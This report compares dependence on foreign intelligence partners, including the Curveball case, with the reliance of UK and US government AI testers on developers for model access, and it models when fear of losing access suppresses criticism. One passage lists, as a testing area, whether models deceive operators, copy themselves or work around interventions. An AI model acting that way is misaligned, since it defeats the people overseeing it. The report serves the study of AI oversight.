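# Dependence on foreign intelligence partners, and whether government AI testers depend on AI developers in the same way

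## How intelligence partnerships and government AI testing work

A public body that needs another party's cooperation to do its work may find it hard to criticise that party. Intelligence services are in this position when they rely on other countries' services for reports they could not have obtained themselves. Government bodies that test advanced AI models are in it too, because they get most of the models from the companies that build them, largely under voluntary agreements. There are decades of intelligence cases to draw on in judging whether such bodies can still criticise their suppliers, but much less evidence about AI testers, because the first state body devoted to testing advanced models dates only from 2023.

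Access dependence means that a body can do its work only if another party keeps supplying it with material. It differs from financial dependence, since a tester funded entirely by taxpayers may still have little to test if the companies stop sending models.

### Liaison between intelligence services

Liaison is cooperation between the intelligence services of different countries, above all the exchange of intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships*, US and foreign services exchange both raw data, such as an intercepted call, and finished intelligence, which is an assessment that analysts have put together from several sources. They also run joint operations, train each other's officers and host each other's equipment. They share finished intelligence more often than raw data because it reveals less about any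 one of the supplier's sources, but the recipient then has no means of checking the conclusion.

Even the largest intelligence services need partners. A local service may have informants, languages and contacts in places an outsider cannot enter, and it can often act faster. The Belfer Center's *Intelligence and International Cooperation*, a 2009 memo by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz, adds that a partner can make arrests or carry out raids in its own territory, and can make an American operation look like a local one. Some partners are useful because of where they are. In 1983, Japanese intercepts of talk between ground controllers and pilots helped the United States work out what had happened to Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter had shot down. After the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States chose to leave parts of the world to its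 partners because it had no access there or did not want to pay for coverage.

*Foreign Intelligence Liaison* (Sims, 2006) distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric exchange. On the usual reading of those words, an exchange is symmetric when two services swap intelligence of about equal worth, and asymmetric when one side supplies more intelligence than it gets back and receives something else to make up the difference, such as weapons or political support. Iran under the Shah is a clear example of asymmetry. His government let the United States collect signals from Soviet missile tests at two listening sites in northern Iran, and received large amounts of military aid in return.

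Asymmetric deals tie intelligence to the other things the two governments want from each other, so a dispute over one of them can end intelligence cooperation. In January 2018 the Trump administration suspended security aid to Pakistan, and Pakistan responded by ending its counterterrorism intelligence cooperation. Sims considered relationships that involve political or military deals especially hard to manage. She advised the US government to balance its dependency by investing in its own collection, using both satellites and human sources.

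Very little of this is legally enforceable. US agencies usually set out each relationship in a memorandum of understanding. The Congressional Research Service counts hundreds of these, generally classified and none legally binding, so the recipient cannot go to court if a partner stops delivering what it promised.

### Benefits, risks and three effects of dependence

The Congressional Research Service names five benefits of liaison for the United States: warning of attacks, wider geographic coverage, corroboration of its own sources, quicker access to crisis areas, and a back channel to governments with which it has no diplomatic relations. It also names a longer list of risks. A partner may have poor security or be spying on the United States. The partner may not survive political turmoil. It may slant its reports to influence American policy, or gather its information by illegal or unethical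 means. The other two risks, incomplete vetting of foreign sources and over-reliance on a partner's capabilities, matter most for this report.

Over-reliance tends to build up slowly. In the 1970s the United States cut back its own intelligence collection and relied on SAVAK, the Shah's intelligence service, for information about Iran. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the reasons Washington failed to understand the unrest that brought the Shah down. SAVAK existed to protect the Shah, which made it a poor source on how unpopular he was. Cuts in the 1990s had a similar result. The congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed "excessive reliance on foreign liaison services" for the lack of American sources inside al-Qaeda. After each round of cuts, Congress stepped in to restore some of the country's own collection.

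Depending on a supplier can cause harm in at least three ways, which are the basis for comparing intelligence services with AI testers.

- **Unvetted sources.** Vetting means checking who a source is, how the source knows what is claimed, and whether the source is reliable. When a partner runs the source, the partner does the vetting, and the recipient may never meet the person. The best-known failure is Curveball, the German service's source whose invented reports on Iraqi weapons influenced the American decision to invade in 2003.
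- **Conditions on use.** Under the control principle, whoever supplies intelligence decides how the recipient may use it and who else may see it. Practitioners also call this originator control or the third-party rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rule can shut out even the bodies that oversee the recipient. It follows that a service may hold material which shows its partner in a bad light and need that partner's consent to show it to anyone.
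- **Reluctance to press the partner.** A recipient that fears losing access may leave awkward questions unasked. The word for this is chill: criticism that a body withholds, delays or softens for fear of losing access, whether or not anyone has made a threat.

This reluctance has exceptions. A former CIA director quoted by the Congressional Research Service said the agency had cut off some partner services over human rights abuses, not just threatened to. He was defending his own agency, and he named no partner. Still, a large service with many partners can do without one more easily than a small service can.

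### The British and American testing bodies

The UK government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as the successor to a smaller Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute's mission, according to its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The government's case for a state tester was that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that had built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Ministers wanted external evaluations free of commercial pressure. They also held that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the tests require secret knowledge.

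In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). A minister told the UK Parliament that the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up AISI's parent department, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. In October 2026 ministers promised it a further £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

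The American body has changed its name more often. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described it as a testing ground for new models and said it worked with companies on evaluation and standards. The name in that headline did not last. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST (NIST, 2025). In a US Department of Commerce statement, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

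By late November 2026 the centre had another new title, and its official NIST page was headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording matches an executive order by President Trump that renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects inside the US space agency. The same NIST page lists an assessment of a Chinese model that still uses the older abbreviation, CAISI.

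CAISI's mandate is more mixed than AISI's. NIST has it evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines US adversaries' AI systems for back doors and foreign influence. But CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in the US government, and it is meant to guard American technology against what NIST calls burdensome foreign regulation. If CAISI were lenient with an American company, its mandate might be enough to explain why, even if CAISI had no fear of losing access.

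### What happens in a pre-deployment test

Both bodies carry out pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. The developer first gives the testers access to the unreleased model. The testers then set it tasks that bear on a particular danger. AISI's founding document listed four areas for its early work:

- dual-use capabilities, for example whether a model can help a criminal break into computers or help someone acquire a weapon;
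- effects on society, such as manipulation, biased outputs and damage to democratic institutions;
- the strength of the safeguards, which testers probe by attacking the whole system or by examining its parts one at a time;
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or work around attempts to intervene.

Measuring a model's capabilities requires a different version of the model than testing its safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, testers learn that a safeguard worked but not how much the model knows. CAISI stated in May 2026 that, for this reason, developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are not available to the public, and testers can get them only from the developer. By that month, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its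 agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

Test findings go to people who can act on them. CAISI said its agreements had led to voluntary product improvements by the companies and a clearer understanding of AI within government. Whether to publish the findings is decided separately. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised in 2023 that AISI would share its results with other countries where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", a condition that allows it to share little.

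Neither AISI nor CAISI licenses models or blocks their release. The British government wrote into AISI's founding terms that it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions. NIST's list of CAISI's functions includes guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements and evaluations, but no power to block a release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that only legislation could give it one.

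British MPs have asked for that legislation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when a company and the state disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants a new regulator with power to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would continue to supply technical evidence. These are recommendations, and AISI had no such powers at the time of the report.

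### What would count as evidence of a chill

When a tester examines a model and publishes nothing critical, this is a chill only if the tester had criticism to make, was free to publish it and held back for fear of losing access. It may instead have found nothing to criticise, or a contract with the developer may forbid it to publish. Its own government may also forbid publication, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one.

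The possible reasons a tester publishes no unfavourable findings look alike from outside, but they should leave somewhat different traces. A contractual ban would normally block favourable results as well as unfavourable ones. Secrecy for security reasons should mainly cover methods and dangerous details, leaving the tester able to give a general verdict. Fear of losing access would discourage publication of unfavourable findings alone, probably more so when access looks insecure. If the model really was sound, independent researchers who test it after release should also find little wrong with it.

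The best evidence would be a document or witness showing directly that officials cut or delayed a criticism to keep a company's goodwill. A draft much harsher than the published version would also count, if factual corrections or security concerns could not explain the changes. Without such evidence, one can look for a change in tone when a tester gains guaranteed access or nearly loses it.

Another comparison uses open-weight models, which anyone can test without permission because the developer has published their parameters. If a tester were consistently harsher about these than about models it has to request access to, a chilling effect would be one possible explanation, but not the only one. The assessment that NIST lists covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and CAISI has instructions to look for faults in adversaries' systems. Harsh findings about GLM-5.2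 could result from those instructions or from faults in the model itself.

Published criticism does not settle the matter either, because a tester can publish a mild complaint and leave out a serious one. A tester that is guarded in its published reports may also be much franker with ministers. Late in 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* linked that letter, along with a cyberattack on a government department, to his new commitment to push for major safeguards. If testers held back criticism only in their published reports, they would do less damage than if they also held it back in their advice to ministers.

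## Theory: when fear of losing access suppresses criticism

In theory, a tester that depends on a company for unreleased models may suppress criticism to keep its access. The company is free to stop sending models, and a critical report may reduce its sales or the public's trust in it, which gives it a reason to stop. The tester can foresee this, so it weighs the value of publishing the report against the possible loss of future models. If the possible loss outweighs the report's value, the tester withholds the report or tones it down.

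Any of these steps may fail in practice. For example, the company may need the tester too much to cut it off, or the tester's staff may publish regardless of the consequences. Research on intelligence sharing, and on how people respond when an organisation treats them badly, helps explain when the argument holds.

### Partners that are hard to check and costly to lose

*Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (Walsh, 2007) analyses liaison as a bargain in which each state weighs the benefits of more and better intelligence against the possibility that its partner will cheat, or "defect". A supplier can fabricate intelligence, hold back something that might lead the recipient to act against the supplier's interests, or claim better sources than it has. The recipient may never find out, because it rarely sees the sources. Fear of a bad reputation does little to deter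 cheating, since a recipient that accused its partner in public would have to reveal details of the disputed intelligence.

Intelligence partners that specialise gain more from cooperating, but they also lose more if the cooperation ends. Walsh imagines two states that watch the same country. One photographs its military sites from above, and the other runs agents inside its government. Together they learn more for less money. But if the first state points its cameras somewhere else, the second may have almost no reliable information about missile production, and it cannot easily turn its agents to that task. An AI tester is in a similar position after it has spent years designing tests for unreleased models and hiring people to run them. Much of that investment loses its value if developers stop providing the models.

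Walsh mainly asks how states can cooperate despite the risk of cheating. His answer is hierarchy, in which one state accepts another's authority over part of its intelligence work. The dominant state interprets the agreement, monitors its partner and may punish a breach. He expects states to agree to hierarchy when both gain a lot from sharing, cheating would do serious harm, and the burden of supervision is manageable.

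His clearest example is the Gehlen Organization, a group of former German army intelligence officers who collected intelligence on the Soviet bloc for the United States after the Second World War. The Americans valued its reports but did not trust it, so the CIA attached its own officers to each department, received all the reports and insisted on knowing who worked there. The United States also paid for much of the work. But even a partner with this much power may choose not to ask awkward questions. The United States made concessions to keep the arrangement going, and eventually stopped insisting on thorough checks for war criminals. Dozens of the organisation's staff had served in the SD or the Gestapo, the Nazi security services.

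Walsh draws on only two relationships, both from the early Cold War. He accepts that supervision was easier in Germany because American troops occupied the country. The United States settled for much less control in its relationship with Britain, whose interests were closer to its own.

AISI and CAISI have no comparable authority over AI companies. The nearest equivalent to the CIA officers in Gehlen's departments would be embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

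### Why nobody has to make a threat

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm or organisation they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He used loyalty to mean an attachment that makes people more likely to complain than to leave.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a citizen and a government. The government takes something worth 1 from the citizen. She can leave, accept the loss, or protest, which lowers her payoff. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay. Her staying is worth L to the government.

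The solution starts from the last move, when the government has ignored the protest and the citizen decides whether to leave. She leaves only if she would be better off elsewhere. If she would stay, the government can safely ignore her. If she would leave, the government compares losing her with giving back what it took, and it gives that back only if L is greater than 1. A protest therefore works only when the citizen could credibly leave and the government needs her.

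Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave by considering how well complaining might work. Clark and colleagues think he had this backwards, because complaints work when the other side believes the person complaining could leave. They note that Hirschman later accepted that the threat of leaving can make complaints more effective.

If the tester is in the citizen's position, it can complain privately to a company about, say, too little time to test a model, but the company has little reason to listen unless the tester could walk away and the company would lose something if it did. A published report is more powerful than the complaints in the game because it can influence customers, journalists and legislators even if the company ignores it.

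The game can also describe a tester withholding criticism, with the developer in the citizen's position and the tester in the government's. The harm is now a critical report, and the developer can leave by withdrawing its models. Clark and colleagues extend their game so that the government first decides whether to take anything from the citizen. If it needs her and knows that she can leave, it takes nothing, and she never has to protest. Similarly, if a tester values future access more than its report and expects the developer to leave if it publishes, it says nothing critical, and the developer never has to object.

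Clark and colleagues see their result as close to an older Marxist argument that business owners can influence a government without saying much because they can move their investments elsewhere. They did not write about AI testing. Their basic game assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants, but a real tester has to guess what the developer wants.

### An illustrative model of the decision to publish

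A simple model can show how much the guess matters. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual tester. Suppose a tester has found a fault in a model, and define four quantities:

- B is the value to the tester of publishing a critical report instead of staying silent.
- A is the value of access in each round of testing.
- d is the discount factor, the weight that the tester gives to the next round relative to the present one.
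- q is the probability that publishing the report ends access for good.

The tester already has the current model, so it risks only later rounds. These are worth dA + d²A + d³A and so on, which adds up to dA/(1−d). A silent tester keeps all of this. A tester that publishes gains B and keeps future access with probability 1−q. It should therefore publish if

B > q · d · A / (1 − d).

With A = 10 and d = 0.9, future access is worth 90. Suppose publishing a report is worth 10. If the tester puts the risk of losing access at 5%, the expected loss from publishing is 4.5, so it publishes. At 20%, the expected loss is 18, so it stays silent about the same fault. The threshold is a risk of about 11%. An executive's irritable remark, or news that another tester has lost access, could be enough to raise the estimate from 5% to 20%, even if the company makes no threat.

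The tester might also soften the report. Suppose a milder version is worth 6 and carries a 5% risk of losing access. The expected loss is 4.5, so the tester gains 1.5 overall, whereas the full report, with its 20% risk, would leave it 8 worse off. The milder version is then its best choice. A finding worth more than 90 justifies publication even if the tester is certain to lose access. Fear of losing access should therefore have the least effect on the gravest findings, provided the tester recognises how grave they are.

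Fear of losing access suppresses criticism more when people give more weight to the future. If d is 0.5, future access is worth only 10, and a 20% risk of losing it is an expected loss of 2. An official who is about to leave, or an institute that expects ministers to close it, has less reason to protect the relationship.

### When a company would cut access

A sensible estimate of q depends on the company's incentives. Cutting access protects the company from later criticism and perhaps makes other testers more cautious, but it cannot undo a report that the tester has already published. The company also loses the chance to tell customers that a government body has examined its newest models. It may also anger ministers, or persuade legislators to make testing compulsory.

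The company cuts access only if the harm it expects from further criticism is greater than these costs. Suppose it puts that harm at 30, and the lost endorsement and political reaction at 10 combined. A new law would cost it 100, and it believes that cutting access would raise the chance of one by 30 percentage points. The total expected cost is then 40, so it keeps sending models. If it thinks the chance would rise by only 10 points, the total falls to 20 and it cuts the tester off. The tester does not know these figures, so it has to estimate the probability, q, that the harm outweighs the cost.

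Proposals for legislation, like the one from British MPs in November 2026, could therefore protect a tester even if Parliament never acts on them, as long as companies believe that withdrawing their models would make a law more likely. A government that openly opposes regulation weakens this protection, because companies then risk less by withdrawing.

A company can also retaliate without ending access. It might send models later, answer fewer questions or decline to remove safeguards for testing. Outsiders would probably not notice, so this would do the company little political harm. The table shows how this and other changes affect a report worth 10, with the same values of A and d as before.

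| Situation | Value of access at risk | Chance of losing it | Expected cost | Does the tester publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, low risk | 90 | 5% | 4.5 | Yes |
| One supplier, higher risk | 90 | 20% | 18 | No |
| One of five equal suppliers, which react separately | 18 | 20% | 3.6 | Yes |
| Five suppliers that all react together | 90 | 20% | 18 | No |
| Slower cooperation, which costs the tester a quarter of the value | 22.5 | 50% | 11.25 | No |
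| A law that guarantees half the value of access | 45 | 20% | 9 | Yes, narrowly |
| A supplier that needs the tester | 90 | 2% | 1.8 | Yes |

Having several suppliers helps only if they do not act together. If every company takes a harsh report on one of them as a warning, the tester has as much to lose as it would with a single supplier. A tester can also reduce its dependence by gathering its own material, as Sims advised the US government to do. The nearest equivalent for AI testers is to study models that are already public.

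A legal right to models may protect testers less than it appears to. The law can require a company to hand over a model, but testers also benefit from help that is harder to require by law, such as engineers' explanations of how a system works. A company could withdraw that help without breaking the law.

A government tester might be better protected if the developer also needs it. Some government tests draw on secret knowledge about weapons, so a company that wants them can get them only from the government. Walsh describes dominant states that deliberately let themselves depend on a weaker partner, for instance by building listening posts jointly, to show that they will not exploit that partner. A developer that relied on a government tester for part of its safety work would be making a similar commitment.

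Mutual need can also lead to private deals. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* describes an organisation whose leaders can prevent harmful departures by changing policy. Members who have a say in the policy receive a share of the benefit when nobody leaves. A tester and a company that both want to keep working together could make a similar bargain, in which the company repairs a fault before release and the tester publishes a milder report. Users would get a safer model, but the public would learn less about how the company had built it.

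### How much a clean report should reassure

A chill also reduces the value of the favourable reports a tester publishes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe. A safe model has a 95% chance of a clean report, so 760 of the 800 safe models get one. If the tester is candid, an unsafe model has a 10% chance of a clean report, perhaps because the tests miss the fault, so 20 of the 200 unsafe models also get one. Unsafe models then make up 2.6% of the 780 models with clean reports.

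If fear of losing access raises an unsafe model's chance of a clean report to 50%, then 100 of the 860 models with clean reports are unsafe, or 11.6%. That is still below the starting figure of 20%, but more than four times as high as with a candid tester.

Readers would find the change hard to detect, because the share of models with clean reports rises only from 78% to 86%, and that could just as easily mean that companies had begun to build safer models. Readers who knew that fear was suppressing criticism could allow for it, so the danger is greatest for those who take the reports at face value.

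Even a candid tester's work loses much of its value if readers suspect a chill and the tester cannot prove its candour. A reader who thinks a chill is as likely as not should assume that an unsafe model has a 30% chance of getting a clean report, so a model with a clean report has a 7.3% chance of being unsafe.

These figures assume that the tester publishes a report on every model. If it can withhold reports on the bad ones, readers might learn to treat a missing report as a warning, but only if they know which models it has tested.

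### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that the tester values access for its own sake. If access mattered to it only as a chance to publish criticism, and every round revealed an equally serious fault, staying silent would only give it the same choice in the next round. It should therefore publish at once and accept the risk of losing access. Under these conditions, fear of losing access would suppress criticism only if the tester had some other reason to value access.

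A tester may stay silent about a minor fault so that it still has access when a serious one appears. This is sometimes the right decision, but the same reasoning can excuse silence indefinitely, because the next model might always have a worse fault. A tester could limit this danger by deciding in advance what kind of fault it would publish even if it lost access as a result.

Testers can also use their access without publishing anything, by briefing ministers or persuading a company to fix a fault, as CAISI claims to have done. Staying silent in public may then be good policy, but the tester's interests can still differ from the public's. Suppose a report is worth 30 to the public and only 10 to the tester, and publishing it would put access at risk, with an expected loss of 18 to each. The public would gain 12 overall from publication, but the tester would lose 8 and so would withhold the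 report.

The model also omits the drawbacks of staying silent. Officials may believe that hiding a serious finding is wrong, or fear that a colleague will leak it. Suppose a suppressed finding has a 25% chance of becoming public, which would do 40 units of damage to the tester's reputation. The expected loss from silence is then 10. Avoiding that loss and gaining the report's value of 10 together outweigh the expected loss of 18 from publishing at a 20% risk of losing access, so the tester publishes. But concern for reputation can also discourage publishing, because companies may be slow to sign agreements with a tester they expect to be harsh. Theory alone cannot show which effect is stronger, though experiments on auditors offer some evidence.

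### Observations that would distinguish a chill

In Clark and colleagues' game, citizens may be quiet because they are satisfied or because they expect a protest to fail. Silence among testers is just as ambiguous. East Germans appeared loyal to their government for decades, but after Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989 and gave them a way out, large numbers soon joined protests in Leipzig and East Berlin. The equivalent for a tester would be a harsher tone once its access was guaranteed, provided the models had not become worse.

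Counting threats or withdrawals of models would also be misleading, because if a tester always anticipates what a company will tolerate, the company never has to act. Clark and colleagues compare this to military deterrence, where a crisis occurs only after deterrence has failed. Years without a dispute are therefore consistent with severely suppressed criticism as well as with a candid relationship.

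This effect would be easier to detect in cases where the risk of publishing criticism changed but the quality of the models did not. If fear of losing access suppresses criticism, testers should become more critical when a law guaranteeing access looks likely, and more guarded when it looks less likely. Staff who leave for jobs that do not depend on the companies should also become more critical than they were in office, even about models they had tested. Neither pattern would be conclusive. For example, people who resign may have been unusually critical all along.

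The severity of published findings could provide another clue. Mild criticism carries little risk, and the gravest findings may be worth losing access over, so fear of losing access should mainly suppress the findings in between. It would be hard to explain by chance if independent researchers kept discovering moderately serious faults that the tester could have found but never reported.

The most direct check is to follow up the models that received clean reports. Under the figures used earlier, 40 clean reports should include about one unsafe model if the tester is candid, and between four and five if it withholds criticism for fear of losing access. The chance that none of the 40 models is unsafe is roughly one in three for a candid tester and less than 1% for one that withholds criticism. Finding two or three unsafe models would be ambiguous. The check also requires someone other than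 the tester to establish which models were unsafe, and to separate faults the tester missed from faults it found but left out.

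## Case records: intelligence sources the recipient could not check

The US government argued for invading Iraq in 2003 using claims from two men whom foreign intelligence services had questioned. A German intelligence source codenamed Curveball invented reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories. A prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, said Iraq had given al-Qaeda weapons training, but later withdrew his story. Official inquiries have published enough internal messages to show how far the foreign services' secrecy was to blame and how far the Americans disregarded doubts they already had.

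### Curveball's reports

Curveball was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum in Germany. According to the Congressional Research Service, the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, handled him. The fullest account of the case is the *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by the WMD Commission, which Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led. The report refers to the BND only as a "foreign service".

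The BND questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him. He claimed that Iraq had several mobile units for making biological agents, and that one had begun production as early as 1997. He also claimed to have been at the site during a 1998 production run when an accident killed 12 workers.

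He appeared after United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, when American agencies were desperate for new sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. His story also made sense to CIA analysts, who could see why Iraq might put its laboratories on trucks to hide them from inspectors. The analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again.

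The Americans soon became more certain. In December 2000, intelligence officials wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but cautioned that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. They were still relying on Curveball, and nobody had vetted him between the two assessments.

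### The missing checks

The BND refused to let American officers question Curveball. It told them that he would not speak to Americans and, several times, that he spoke no English.

The DIA could have looked for other evidence about him, but it did not try. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit", and that analysts were responsible for validating a source by judging whether his information was believable. But analysts can judge only whether a story is consistent, is technically plausible and fits the access the source claims. A well-informed liar can pass all three tests. Someone also has to establish that the source really had that access, find out what he wants, and make sure no hostile service controls him. The CIA's operations officers routinely attempt this even with sources they cannot meet.

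One American, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA, did meet Curveball before the war. They met in May 2000 so that the officer could check whether Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent, or vaccinated against one, as his story of the accident implied. The result was inconclusive. But the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English, which contradicted one of the BND's reasons for keeping him away from Americans. Curveball also seemed to have a bad hangover. The officer passed this on informally, and the CIA's analysts heard that Curveball might be an alcoholic. The officer's concerns reached supervisors in the CIA's operations branch by email only on 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations.

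Physical evidence also counted against him. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite images of the site he had described showed a wall across the path the trailers supposedly took. American analysts set this aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible, and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. If analysts treat contrary evidence as a sign of deception, no photograph can count against the source. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq’s WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) records that investigators who reached the site after the invasion found block walls two metres high, which Iraq had built by 1997.

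### The doubts of 2002

In April 2002 a second foreign service, which also received Curveball's reports, told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said because he gave so much technical detail. But it doubted that he was wholly reliable, and thought some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Officially, both this service and the BND continued to stand by his reporting.

A blunter warning followed that autumn. The CIA's head of operations, James Pavitt, wanted access to Curveball, so the chief of the division that dealt with the BND asked a BND representative for it over lunch. According to the division chief, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a "fabricator", and that the BND would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief's account is the main evidence for this conversation,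 which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was still investigating in 2006. He said he had passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the CIA had plenty of other evidence for the mobile laboratories.

It had very little. In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. They attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people had supplied one each:

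- an asylum seeker, who took back his claims in October 2003;
- a man whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought to the DIA, and whom the DIA had declared a fabricator in May 2002;
- a source who described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

The drafters also called Curveball "credible". According to the WMD Commission, they apparently meant only that his information was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy. The drafters did not mention that American agencies had no direct access to him.

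### Powell's speech

In December 2002, ahead of a major speech on Iraq, the CIA asked the BND again for access to Curveball. The BND refused on 20 December, but agreed that the Americans could use his information publicly if they protected him. The head of the BND also wrote to the CIA's director, George Tenet. According to a CIA cable on the letter and an accompanying conversation, experts from several services thought the information plausible but could not verify it. Tenet later testified that he had never seen the letter or the cable.

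On 19 December a CIA operations officer and a weapons analyst argued over Curveball in front of an aide to the deputy director, John McLaughlin. The officer pointed out that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time, then tailed off once he received the equivalent of a green card. She added that the corroborated details showed he had been to certain places, but not that he knew of any weapons work there. The analyst answered that his information was detailed, technically accurate and consistent with another source. The aide regarded the analyst as the expert and played down the officer's doubts in his written summary. The officer recalled taking her doubts to Pavitt, who told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and should leave it to the analysts. Pavitt did not remember the meeting, but agreed that the decision was theirs. He and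 the DIA were therefore both relying on analysts, who had no means of vetting Curveball.

Late in January 2003 the CIA asked for transcripts of the BND's interviews. On 27 January its local station replied that it was still trying to get them. It also warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify the information and that "the source himself is problematical".

Powell spoke on 5 February. Nobody had told him of the doubts about Curveball, or that the DIA had declared another of his sources a fabricator nine months earlier. The division chief said he had warned McLaughlin in person and mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin remembered no such warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission could not fully reconcile these accounts. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but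 noted that the criticism became milder when it was put in writing and as it moved up the CIA.

Five senior officials from Germany's BND gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. They insisted that they had warned the Americans about the limits of Curveball's evidence. They said he had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them, and that the Bush administration and the CIA had exaggerated what he said. These officials had their own service's reputation to protect, and their account is hard to reconcile with Curveball's claim that he was present at a fatal production accident.

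### What direct access showed

After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA believed were mobile weapons plants. Curveball recognised some of the components in photographs, but this was not an independent check because it relied on his word. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen.

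The group's investigators could now question people who had known him. His former supervisors said they had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. A relative said he had been abroad for long periods between 1995 and 1999. In January 2004 the CIA obtained travel records confirming that he had been out of Iraq at the time of the supposed accident, and most of its analysts stopped believing him.

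Even then, senior managers were slow to abandon him as a source. Analysts told the WMD Commission that their managers worried about how a reversal would look to the CIA's leaders and the White House. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that the agency had moved two analysts out of their jobs for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. The CIA's inspector general gave reasons for the delay that reflected less badly on the agency, including that it was still trying to get access to Curveball. The BND's refusal to grant that access had made his claims harder to check, and it now also gave managers a reason to put off withdrawing them.

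The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. The interviewers asked how trailers could have passed through the wall shown in satellite images, and he could not or would not explain. They concluded that he had invented his story, and the agency suspected he had done so to get asylum. The CIA formally withdrew his reporting that May, more than a year after the invasion.

### Al-Libi and the lost qualification

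Unlike Curveball, al-Libi was first held by the United States, which had detained him by early 2002 and later transferred him to a foreign service that press accounts have identified as Egypt's. He told a foreign service that Iraq had agreed to train two al-Qaeda associates in chemical or biological weapons, beginning in December 2000. The two men had left for Iraq and not returned, so he could not know whether any training had taken place.

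The DIA doubted al-Libi almost at once. On 22 February 2002 its analysts pointed out that he had not named the Iraqis involved, the materials or the location. They thought he was more likely to be deliberately misleading his questioners than to be ignorant of these details. They suggested that, after several weeks of interviews, he might be telling his questioners whatever would keep their interest. They also thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to help a group he could not control. The analysts reached these conclusions from the content of the reports and what they knew of Iraq, without meeting al-Libi.

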